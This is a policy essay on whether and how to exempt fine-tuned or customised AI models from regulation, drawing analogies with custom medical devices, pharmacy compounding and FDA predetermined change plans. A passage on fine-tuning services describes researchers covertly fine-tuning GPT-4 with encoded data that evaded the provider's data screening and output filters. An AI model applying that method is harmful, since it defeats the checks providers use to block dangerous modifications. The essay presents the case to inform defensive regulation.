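Medicine has a longer record of exempting products made for one person. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk medical device normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Section 520(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts custom devices from this requirement. Congress revised the exemption in 2012, and the FDA's *Custom Device Exemption* (2014) explains how the agency applies it.

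A doctor or dentist must order the device, either for a named patient or for a special need in their own practice. It must treat a condition that no other device available in the country can treat, and the condition must be so rare that a clinical study would be impractical. The manufacturer can't advertise the finished device to the public, and can make no more than five units of any one type a year. An example might be an artificial disc for a man 7 feet 2 inches tall whose neck is too large for the discs on the market.

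The FDA counts patients instead of objects. If a manufacturer makes an implant in four sizes and the surgeon uses one, the four implants count as one unit, provided that the surgeon destroys or returns the other three. Otherwise they count as four. Two replacement knees ordered together for the same patient also count as one unit. Under a similar rule for AI, if a provider trained five trial versions of an adapter for a user and deleted four, the five would count as one adapter.

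The limit applies to each type of device. Devices are of the same type if they don't differ significantly in purpose, design, materials or anything else that affects safety. Without that grouping, a manufacturer could avoid the limit by altering a screw slightly after every five patients. A million letters adapters share a base, a training procedure and a purpose, so they would probably be one type, and the provider would reach the limit after five customers. The laboratory model would be within the limit because it is a one-off.

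The reason for the device exemption doesn't apply well to adapters either. Congress exempted devices that have too few patients for manufacturers to study them. Software can run hundreds of test prompts on a single adapter in minutes, so having only one user doesn't prevent testing. It would also be hard to show that the letters adapter meets the condition that nothing else will do, since saved notes and sample letters might serve the user nearly as well.

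A drafter could more usefully borrow the duties that the custom device exemption leaves in place. The exemption waives only approval and mandatory performance standards. Manufacturers must still control design and quality, label the device, report injuries, handle recalls and register with the FDA. They also lose the exemption unless they submit an annual report on the custom devices they supplied. The FDA estimates that each report takes 40 hours on average, which would cost a large AI provider almost nothing.

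A device isn't custom just because it is made to fit one patient. Manufacturers shape many implants from a patient's scans, within a range of dimensions that the FDA has already reviewed. These implants go through ordinary review because patients who need them are common enough to study. The letters adapter is more like these implants than like the disc for the very tall man. The FDA's predetermined change plans for software similarly rely on limits reviewed in advance.

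### Australia's exemption and its reform

Australia's exemption for custom-made medical devices covered devices of any risk level. From 2002, a manufacturer could supply a device without entering it in the national register, which was normally required for sale, if a health professional had specified its design for a particular patient. The manufacturer had to notify the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), once for each kind of device, keep records for five years and report any injuries.

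According to the TGA's *Proposed regulatory scheme for personalised medical devices, including 3D-printed devices* (2019), officials originally expected mostly low-risk products, such as glass eyes and prescription lenses. They also thought that health professionals would take responsibility for how the devices performed, and that a patient was better off with an uninspected custom device than with an unsuitable one or none.

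Then 3D printing and better medical imaging made it practical to produce complex implants to order. The exemption covered every class of device, so hip implants qualified on the same terms as shoe inserts. The TGA warned that manufacturers had an incentive to fit their products to the exemption. It also had almost no data on how many exempt devices there were or how often they failed, because its powers to demand information mostly covered devices on the register.

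In arguing for reform, the TGA had good evidence that the exemption was being used more widely than intended, but not that custom-made devices had injured many people. Its examples of harm were metal hip replacements, breast implants and vaginal mesh, all mass-produced. It had so little data that it could hardly have known how many people custom-made devices had injured.

The reform took effect on 25 February 2021. It created a category of patient-matched devices, which a manufacturer makes to fit a patient within a design range it has already validated. The manufacturer is responsible for these devices. Most devices that used to be classed as "custom-made" are now patient-matched. The custom-made category is now narrower and covers devices for patients whose health professional finds nothing suitable on the market.

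According to the TGA's *Project overview*, patient-matched devices can stay off the register until 1 July 2029. After that, only the first five devices of a kind that a supplier provides in a financial year will be exempt, and these must still meet safety and advertising rules. Responses to the 2019 consultation were positive overall, but once the changes began, several sectors objected to the burden, and the TGA proposed releasing some low-risk products from its rules.

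The reform will therefore have taken more than eight years from its start to its full application. Narrowing an exemption is slow once businesses depend on it. An AI exemption written for letters adapters could develop in the same way if providers later used it for models like the biology company's. Excluding hazardous fields from the start would be easier than removing them later, and an expiry date would require legislators to check whether the original assumptions still held.

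### Pharmacy compounding and the 2012 outbreak

Compounding means preparing a drug for a particular patient, for example by leaving out an ingredient that the patient is allergic to. Under section 503A of the same American statute, a pharmacist can do this on a prescription without getting the resulting product approved.

In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, shipped contaminated steroid injections to customers across the country. The final table in *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists 753 cases and 64 deaths. *Former Owner of Defunct New England Compounding Center Resentenced to 14 Years*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in 2021, gives the same number of cases, in 20 states, but more than 100 deaths. The higher figure may include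 later deaths or ones that the CDC attributed to other causes.

The pharmacy avoided FDA oversight by claiming to fill prescriptions for individual patients, but it routinely sold drugs in bulk without valid prescriptions. Some prescriptions were fake, with names such as "Michael Jackson" and "Diana Ross". It also shipped drugs before the sterility results came back. Proper use of the exemption doesn't involve fraud or bad hygiene, but the fraud worked because the pharmacy's claim to serve individuals kept inspectors away, and apparently nobody was comparing the names with the shipments.

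Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013. It created a category of outsourcing facilities, which can supply compounded drugs without a prescription for each patient but must follow federal manufacturing standards and accept FDA inspections. BakerHostetler's *Note of caution to compounding pharmacies* explains that registration is voluntary. A pharmacy that wants less scrutiny can therefore still present itself as a traditional one, but it must then supply compounded drugs only for individual prescriptions.

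Some harm also appeared late. McCotter, Smith and colleagues, in *Update on Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone Injections*, describe a patient who developed meningitis 26 months after an injection, and say it is unclear whether the injection caused it. A regulator that judged an exemption by reported injuries could wait years for an answer that might still be ambiguous.

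### "Personalised" weight-loss drugs

A more recent dispute concerns semaglutide and tirzepatide, the drugs sold as Wegovy and Zepbound for weight loss. The FDA put both on its shortage list in 2022, which allowed pharmacies and outsourcing facilities to make copies. Telehealth companies built a large business selling these copies. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, so sellers needed another legal basis for the copies.

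The obvious restriction is individual need. Under section 503A, a pharmacy can't make drugs that are "essentially a copy" of a commercial product regularly or in inordinate amounts. The National Law Review's *Not Joking Around* (2026) explains that the FDA considers a compounded drug essentially a copy if it has the same active ingredient, a similar strength and the same route of administration, unless the prescriber documents a change that makes a significant difference to that patient. The agency doesn't intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions a month for such a copy.

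Adding vitamin B12 to semaglutide doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In April 2026 the FDA gave this mixture as an example of a product that it may still consider a copy. *The Vitamin Alibi* (Pitts, 2026), an opinion piece by a former FDA official, calls the practice regulatory evasion. Defenders of compounding argue that it widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need a version that nobody sells (Pifer Parduhn, *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*, 2026). The price argument has little to do with individual need, although lower prices probably explain much of the demand.

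The FDA has focused heavily on marketing. From September 2025 it sent dozens of warning letters about misleading advertising. On 5 February 2026 the telehealth company Hims & Hers launched a compounded weight-loss pill, and the health department referred the matter to the Justice Department, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA's Makary Declares Upcoming Crackdown On GLP-1 Claims, Importation* (2026). The next day FDA Commissioner Martin Makary, in *FDA Intends to Take Action Against Non-FDA-Approved GLP-1 Drugs*, announced plans to restrict the active ingredients of mass-marketed copies. Hims & Hers soon withdrew the pill. On 3 March the FDA issued another 30 warning letters to telehealth companies, according to Mondaq's *GLP‑1 Compliance*.

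The "essentially a copy" test would be useful for AI. In the earlier example of a programming upgrade sold as customisation, the small amount of data taken from each customer would be equivalent to the vitamin. A regulator could ask whether the customer's own material made a significant difference to how the model served that customer. For the letters adapter it clearly does, because without the letters the model would have no style to imitate.

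Borrowing a ban on advertising would be riskier. It would be an odd condition for letters adapters, since people have to learn that the service exists. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising particular compounded drugs as a violation of free speech.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

In both fields, a company can sell one recipe to many people and describe each sale as individual treatment. Williams and colleagues instead draw a comparison with licensed medicines, where a manufacturer's change to a drug affects every patient who takes it. Such a change is more like an update to a base model than an adapter for one person.

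The largest difference is that adapters are easier to copy than drugs or devices. The New England pharmacy needed ingredients, staff and clean rooms for every batch, and the FDA can stop semaglutide shipments at the border. An adapter posted online costs almost nothing to copy and needs no further supplies. Caps of five devices a year or four prescriptions a month work partly because exceeding them takes visible effort. A regulator could enforce a cap on adapters only where a provider controlled access.

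Medicine also puts a licensed professional between the customer and the manufacturer. A doctor has to order the custom device or write the prescription, and can lose their licence for doing so dishonestly. Nobody has that role when a user asks for an adapter. The provider could check the request, but it earns money by approving it.

In other respects AI is easier to regulate. A provider can switch off a defective adapter on its own machines, which a surgeon can't do in the same way with a defective implant. The provider can also test every adapter before release, while a pharmacist may have to destroy a vial to test it for sterility. These advantages mostly disappear once the weights leave the provider.

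### Harm to people who did not consent

The exemptions in medicine also depend on the patient's consent. A patient who accepts an untested implant takes most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. This is a reasonable basis for exempting some AI modifications too. If a user chooses a blunter model and it hurts his feelings, the harm falls on him.

A user's consent covers much less when the model affects other people. Recital 13 of the AI Act, which helps to interpret the definition of a deployer, acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its user. The user of the letters adapter can consent to the use of her own letters, but she can't consent for the friend whose illness they describe, or for someone who receives a fraudulent letter written with the adapter after she posts the adapter online.

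The clinic chose its model, but the patient suffers if a summary leaves out an allergy. The clinic could ask its patients to agree, though a patient with no other clinic nearby has little real choice. Consent is almost irrelevant for the laboratory model, because if the model helped someone make a pathogen, the victims could be anywhere, and no contract between the company and the provider could bind them.

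Even the user's own consent depends on what she knows. Someone who orders an adapter trained on her letters has no reason to suspect that the training may weaken the model's refusals. The provider could tell her, but that wouldn't protect other people from what the modified model writes.

A drafter could let a user waive only the checks that protect her, such as a test of whether the adapter flatters her. Tests of refusals and dangerous capabilities protect other people, so no user should be able to waive them.

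### Writing the condition

For the letters adapter, the condition could require a named user, training on that user's own material, and access limited to the user and perhaps a few household members. Components that the provider puts into many adapters would count as one modification, and the exemption would end if anyone made the adapter public. A provider could train any number of such adapters, because a limit like the FDA's would shut down the service without making any one adapter safer.

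The clinic doesn't fit this definition, and stretching "individual" to cover it would also cover the hospital chain. Writing a separate provision for organisations would be more honest. That provision could limit use to the organisation's staff, forbid them to pass on the weights, and require tests that take account of patients. The laboratory model could easily meet the first two conditions, so the provision would also need to exclude models that training had made significantly better at hazardous work.

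## Approving a range of changes in advance

A regulator can approve a base model together with a predetermined change plan, which describes the changes a developer may make later and the tests each changed version must pass. This is a middle option between exempting every individual modification and reviewing each one. A version that stays within the plan can go to users immediately, and any other version goes back to the regulator. This would suit a clinic that wants to retrain its model on new notes every few months without changing what the model is used for.

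### The FDA's plans for medical devices

Manufacturers generally have to make another submission to the FDA when they change a medical device after approval, a process poorly suited to software that improves with new data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed the "predetermined change control plan" as a solution in 2019, and Congress put it into law in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without another submission.

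The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that manufacturers must carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies, and need a new submission if they can't follow its methods or meet its acceptance criteria. The guidance has the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which describes them in detail.

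The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining to reduce false alarms or accepting images from more cameras. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether the updates will be automatic. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

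The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that small losses in performance don't add up unnoticed. If a version fails the tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

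In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. For an AI model, the provider would include the case of a user who has both an adapter and memory switched on.

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Manufacturers just have to document smaller changes. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

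### Changes that differ by site or patient

The FDA allows plans in which devices of the same type change in different ways, depending on the hospital or even the patient. The manufacturer must describe which local conditions justify a different version and tell users about the version they have, including any changes specific to their site.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition to improve its performance at individual sites. The manufacturer follows the protocol, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and updates only the sites concerned, so it needs no new submission. In a second version, the manufacturer makes the same planned change but has to use a different reference standard, which defines what counts as a correct answer, so it needs a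 new submission.

The letters adapter would suit this approach well. A provider could get one plan approved for its whole service. The plan would name the user's own letters as the reason each version differs, and would set automatic tests and fixed limits for every adapter. The regulator would review the procedure once instead of reviewing a million adapters.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had an authorised plan. About 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

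The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have yet to be identified. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices. The FDA also finalised its guidance only in December 2024, so many of these devices predate it. But if device manufacturers, which tend to have regulatory staff, find a plan hard to write, a clinic with 40 employees will find it harder.

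Eglovitch does not break down the plans by the types of change they cover. One documented case is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the manufacturer checked that the update was no worse for subgroups of patients. These conditions are demanding but easy to write down, because the software has one job and each answer is right or wrong.

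### Clauses for systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The exception resembles the FDA's plans but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. A provider could write "periodic retraining on clinical data" and argue that this covers everything the clinic might do. It is also unclear whether a model that a clinic retrains every three months "continues to learn", although the Act's general definition of substantial modification separately excludes changes that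 the provider planned for in the initial assessment.

A proposed reform would add change plans to the EU's medical device rules too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* welcomes this, because the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices that never change. It also warns that a plan helps only with changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying, and that manufacturers of innovative products often can't foresee them.

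Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, SB 24-205, had a similar clause, since repealed. The law applied new duties after a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. It exempted a change that resulted from a system's continued learning if the deployer, or a contractor working for it, had determined the change in advance in its initial impact assessment and the technical documentation included the change.

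The main difference is that the EU exception relies on the provider to plan the changes, while Colorado's clause relied on the deployer. The provider may not know the clinic exists, but under Colorado's clause an organisation in the clinic's position could have planned its own changes. However, deployers could set their own limits, because no official had to approve the impact assessment first. An approval law could let deployers plan the changes, as Colorado did, and require an official to review the plan first, as the FDA does.

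### Models judged similarly safe or safer

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead lets providers compare the finished model with one they have already assessed. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers of a model with systemic risk normally have to bring in independent external evaluators, but they don't have to for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

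The provider has to know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Usually, the reference model will have gone through the code's full assessment. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider's risk analysis finds no materially different way for it to cause serious harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk.
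3. The provider knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

This approach doesn't require anyone to predict the change. It also gives sensible results for frontier-model modifications. An adapter trained on someone's letters would probably pass the benchmarks, but the provider would have to check refusals to meet the third condition. The laboratory model would probably fail the second condition, since the company is paying for higher scores in biology. However, the provider judges its own model, and quick benchmarks can miss abilities that appear only when a reviewer tries to elicit them.

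### Filing and registration in China

China regulates a company that builds on an approved model less strictly than one that offers its own. Anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. Under technical requirements published in 2024, the model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer.

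In China, a company whose application directly calls a model that someone else has already filed can usually register with the local internet regulator, which is simpler than filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and 105 applications registered during that year.

The official wording covers applications that "directly" call a filed model, through a programming interface or by other means, and doesn't mention fine-tuning. A company that downloads a filed model, retrains it and runs the result no longer calls the filed model, so it should expect to need a full filing. It is less clear whether a full filing is needed when the original provider trains and hosts a customer's adapter. A careful company would ask the local office before relying on registration.

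If fine-tuning does rule out the simpler route of registration, an application that puts a user's letters in the model's input could still register, but one that uses an adapter trained on those letters would need a full filing. The clinic would probably need neither in China, because the rules cover services offered to the public and only the clinic's staff use the model.

### Whether a modification stays within its declared scope

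A change plan assumes that a modification mostly changes what the modifier meant to change. The preprint *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tested this assumption for language models. Before training, the developer declares a scope, such as medical questions. Afterwards, the old and new models answer the same questions, and every changed answer outside the scope counts as leakage. Because the test only compares the two models' answers, it does not require knowing the correct ones.

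The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical exam questions. It changed 22.1% of the model's answers to medical questions, but also 9.9% of its answers to other questions. Since most of the test questions weren't medical, only about a third of the changed answers fell within the declared scope. Running the original model again with its questions grouped differently changed 0.7% of answers, so chance explains little of this. For Llama-3.1-8B, 15.9% of answers to non-medical questions changed.

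An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the Qwen model's accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points even though 7.7% of its answers there switched between right and wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers taught a model to classify science and technology news as business. It learned the rule, but 90% of the answers it changed were to questions unrelated to classifying news. Business had always been option C in the training examples, and the model had partly learned to choose C. Shuffling the options reduced the leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

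The remedy that worked was to penalise the model during training for departing from its original answers on other questions. This reduced leakage three- to sevenfold for most adapters, and brought it down to 1.6–2.9% for full fine-tuning with small training steps. On one of the two main models, it also removed part of a small improvement in medicine.

Usama and Qadir also calculate how much testing is needed to show that a model meets a limit. If the tester sees no changed answers outside the scope, 451 questions are enough to show with 95% confidence that leakage is below 2%, even if the tester checks the results continuously and stops as soon as they are good enough. In simulations, a standard calculation repeated after every five questions wrongly passed 33% of models whose leakage was exactly at the limit.

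Leakage can add up over successive updates. If each of four updates changes at most 5% of answers outside its scope, the last version could differ from the first on as many as 20%.

Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, merely regrouping the original model's questions changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its answers, and no modified model could pass. A regulator can therefore use this method to catch a modification that has spread too far, but not to certify that a chatbot's conversation has stayed the same.

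### A sample plan for the clinic model

For example, a plan for the clinic could limit the model's approved purpose to summarising and tidying up notes for the clinic's own staff.

The clinic may train the model up to four times a year, each time on up to 100 million tokens of notes its clinicians wrote, with names and other identifiers removed. It may add harmful requests paired with refusals if none of them appear in the tests. It may not use text the model wrote unless a clinician has corrected and signed it, because the model could otherwise learn to repeat its own mistakes. The clinic reserves the notes of a tenth of its patients for testing.

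Each round of training starts from the approved base model rather than the clinic's last version, so small changes don't accumulate. This is affordable because a round costs about $47 under the earlier assumptions.

The clinic then gives the same tests to the base model and the new version.

| Test | Limit for release |
|---|---|
| 440 harmful requests, including medical ones | At most 8 more harmful answers than the base model |
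| 250 safe requests that sound dangerous | At most 12 more refusals than the base model |
| 300 unused notes that mention an allergy | No summary omits the allergy |
| 2,000 multiple-choice questions outside medicine | At most 80 changed answers |
| 400 questions on hazardous biology | At most 20 more correct answers than the base model |

The first limit is strict because the clinic's model has no provider's filters as a backup. The new version in the earlier example, where harmful answers rose from 22 to 35, would fail. A harmless version could also fail by chance. If training had no real effect on refusals but 27 answers still changed, the count would exceed the limit about 6% of the time.

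The clinic should therefore get a second attempt, but not unlimited attempts. A training recipe that passes 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The plan could allow one retry per round, require a record of both results, and suspend the clinic's permission after two failed rounds in a row.

If none of the 300 summaries omits an allergy, the true rate of omission is probably below 1%. The test is also hard to pass, because a model that omits an allergy from one summary in 500 would fail it about 45% of the time (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). The clinic could avoid most failures by having ordinary software copy the allergy list into every summary. Checking all 300 summaries would take a clinician ten hours at two minutes each.

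Eighty changed answers out of 2,000 is 4%, which leaves a margin below a 5% limit. A model whose true rate was 5% would pass only about 2% of the time. Judging by the leakage Usama and Qadir measured, a clinic that trained without any countermeasure would probably fail. A rise in the biology score might only mean that the model refuses less often, but the regulator should find out whether that is the reason.

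The plan also has to specify who grades the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. For the harmful requests, the clinic could use an automatic grader named in the plan and have a clinician grade 50 of the same answers. If the two disagreed on more than five, the result wouldn't count.

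The clinic would have to go back to the regulator before it did any of the following:

- used the model to recommend treatment or to answer patients
- switched to another base model, including a newer release of the same one
- trained on other clinics' notes, images or recordings
- used reinforcement fine-tuning, or deliberately removed refusals
- gave anyone outside its staff access to the model or its weights
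- changed a test, a grader or a limit

In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer whose skin-lesion software is meant for doctors needs a new submission before offering it to patients, because patients face risks that the plan didn't consider.

Few clinics could write this plan themselves. A regulator could approve a template once, publish it and let clinics adopt it by giving notice. The template would need to list approved base models, because a clinic can't supply the evidence about how its base model was trained and tested.

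### What carries over poorly to general models

The FDA's plans depend on the product having a defined intended use. Software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes has a purpose that a few numbers can describe, and the manufacturer must file a new submission if it wants the software to detect collapsed lungs as well. A general model has no comparable boundary, so a regulator has to list the changes it considers harmful and will miss some.

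In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to detect instability better and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to advertise this ability. An unexpected ability in the laboratory model would be dangerous whether or not anyone advertised it, and the provider might not notice it. A plan for that model would therefore need to set a limit on hazardous abilities as well as describe the intended improvement.

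The FDA is still working out how to assess generative AI in medicine. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmark tests. Lenz thinks change plans could help, but criticises the FDA's paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should set acceptance criteria when a model's outputs vary so much.

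The paper also raises the possibility that the developer of a general model could lodge a file about it with the FDA. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. A clinic that knows little about its base model could then refer to the developer's file for the training and safety tests and supply only the evidence about its own changes.

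Providers replace general models every few months, and a plan tied to one base model would lapse each time. An FDA plan doesn't give "blanket permission" for "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A regulator could carry the plan over to a new base model if that model passed the same tests, including tests of fine-tuned copies.

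### Whether worst-case testing can fill the gap

A developer could try to produce the most dangerous modification of its model before release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, rather than list permitted changes. If even that version is acceptably safe, the regulator has little reason to restrict weaker modifications because of the same danger, and it doesn't need to predict what each customer will do. A natural time for the test would be when a provider first offers fine-tuning, which the Great American AI Act draft lists as an example of a substantial modification.

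The result applies only to attackers with no more resources than the testers used. If the testers spent $1 million on computing and used public data, they learned little about what an attacker with $10 million or a biology company with unpublished results could do. Training methods also improve, so an approval based on worst-case testing should expire or require a new test after a year or two.

Worst-case testing also does not cover ordinary failures. Testing a version trained to help with pathogens does not show whether the clinic's version will omit an allergy, or how far the clinic's harmless training data has weakened refusals.

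For the most capable models, the worst-case version may well be unacceptable. The regulator could then approve the base model only on condition that customers stay within a plan, but how well this works depends on the provider's control over training. A provider that trains on its own machines can reject the biology company's data, test the modified model and refuse to release it. If the weights can be downloaded, anyone can ignore the plan, so the regulator should judge the base model by its worst-case version.

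## Assigning responsibility and checking exempt models in use

Conditions on an exemption are useful only if the parties they bind can meet them. Each party's ability to do so depends largely on whether it holds the weights and whether it knows how people will use the model.

### What each party can do

| Party | Screen the training data | Test the result | See how people use it | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
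| Provider that hosts the fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost to privacy | Yes |
| Publisher of open weights | No | Only on its own trial copies | No | No |
| Customer of a provider's service | Yes | Only with the provider's filters on | Among its own staff | It can stop using the model |
| Customer that holds the weights | Yes | Yes, if it has the skills | Yes | Yes, except for leaked copies |

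Williams and colleagues suggest requiring hosts to take some actions that are now optional. A host might have to cut off a customer whose fine-tuning had damaged the model's safeguards, or turn away one that had broken the rules before. Turning away past offenders would require a central register, because a customer that one host had banned could otherwise go to another.

A publisher of open weights has to do most of its work before release, because afterwards its licence is almost its only means of control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, applies to modified versions of the company's weights as well as the originals. But a publisher has no routine way to find out when someone breaks such a policy on their own computer.

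A law that gave every duty to the provider would waste knowledge that only customers have. The clinic knows which omissions would hurt a patient, and the biology company knows what its problems are for and which staff can use the model.

### What fine-tuning services do now

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, hate, self-harm and illicit acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. This is close to the automatic test an exemption would need. The testing suits the letters adapter better than the laboratory model, because no category specifically covers hazardous biology.

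OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, however. In May 2026 it stopped letting organisations new to fine-tuning create models, and its remaining customers can't start training after 6 January 2027. Their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is on 14 January. An exemption should therefore specify the tests it requires rather than rely on any one company's current practice.

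Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for models of the GPT-4o generation, describes two automated checks. The first screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the training if it finds too much. The second simulates conversations with the trained model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed a set rate. The second check matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

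A determined customer may get past such checks. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions. The researchers used encoded text, so neither the data inspection nor the filters on the model's inputs and outputs recognised the harmful material. A provider can make this harder by checking who its customers are and treating unexplained encoded data as suspicious.

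Companies promise less about monitoring after release. According to AWS's *abuse detection* page, Amazon may run automated classifiers on the inputs and outputs of models that customers fine-tune on Bedrock. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, Thinking Machines Lab may monitor customers' content but isn't obliged to. A regulator can't infer from either document that anyone is monitoring a particular model. These are also the companies' own descriptions, and none gives the number of models that failed a check. An exemption could require providers to monitor the models and publish that number every year.

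### Duties limited to the modification

Recital 109 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, states that the duties of someone who modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". The modifier could, for example, add information about its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. The recital also calls for simpler compliance for small firms, and exempts people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes from compliance. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but don't create duties themselves.

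This is sensible for documentation, because a clinic can describe its own notes but knows nothing about the trillions of tokens in the original training data. Risk is harder to divide. The clinic's changes to the weights do nothing without the rest of the model, and if the modified model refuses harmful requests less reliably, that is a property of the whole model. A drafter who borrows the recital's principle should make the modifier responsible for how its change affects the whole model, including effects unrelated to the subject of the data it trained on.

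The recital also helps only modifiers that count as providers, and the EU's compute threshold excludes almost all modifiers from that category. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* advises a company below the threshold to record why its change doesn't make it a provider. That record would protect the company in a dispute, but keeping it wouldn't require anyone to test the model.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission's guidelines don't specify who must keep the documentation accurate after a smaller change. The law firm thinks this duty implicitly falls on the original provider, even if someone else made the change, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they did, so a provider could be responsible for documenting a change it doesn't know about.

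### Contract terms and their limits

Orrick recommends that providers fill this gap by contract. The customer would have to report its modifications promptly, supply documentation and accept audits. It would also have to pay for updates to the provider's regulatory disclosures and reimburse the provider for any fine resulting from the customer's breach. The contract could restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed and specify that a customer who releases the model under its own name becomes the model's provider.

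These terms would work reasonably well for the laboratory model, because the provider can refuse to train it until the company signs. But they mainly protect the provider. A provider might never use its right to audit, and a regulator can't use it on the provider's behalf. The promise to reimburse fines is also worth only what the company can pay. If a company with $500,000 agrees to cover a $5 million fine, the provider will pay most of it. The law should therefore set minimum duties and leave the details to the contract.

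Publishers of open-weight models could lose an EU exemption if their contracts restrict users too much. The exemption frees them from some duties if their licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission permits reasonable safety restrictions on use in areas of significant risk, but Orrick notes that nobody has defined which terms qualify. A clause requiring every clinic to report its fine-tuning and submit to audits might be too restrictive.

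### Testing the base and modified models together

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a more systematic division of work called federated compliance. The original provider tests the base model on standard benchmarks and documents the results. The modifier tests its version in the setting where people will use it. Both versions then undergo the same tests, so that any difference can be traced to the modification.

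The comparison would also help decide who pays after an injury. The modifier would be liable unless the base model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, in which case the original provider would be. If both contributed, the injured person could claim the full amount from either company, and the two would divide the cost between themselves.

This requires an intact copy of the base model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of base models. If a provider hadn't deposited its model, the law would presume that the base model was at fault until the provider proved otherwise, if necessary by showing evidence in confidence to a neutral third party. They accept that this presumption would need new legislation. The scheme would be particularly useful for models that providers retire quickly, because a claim about a fine-tuned version could reach court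 years after the base model was withdrawn.

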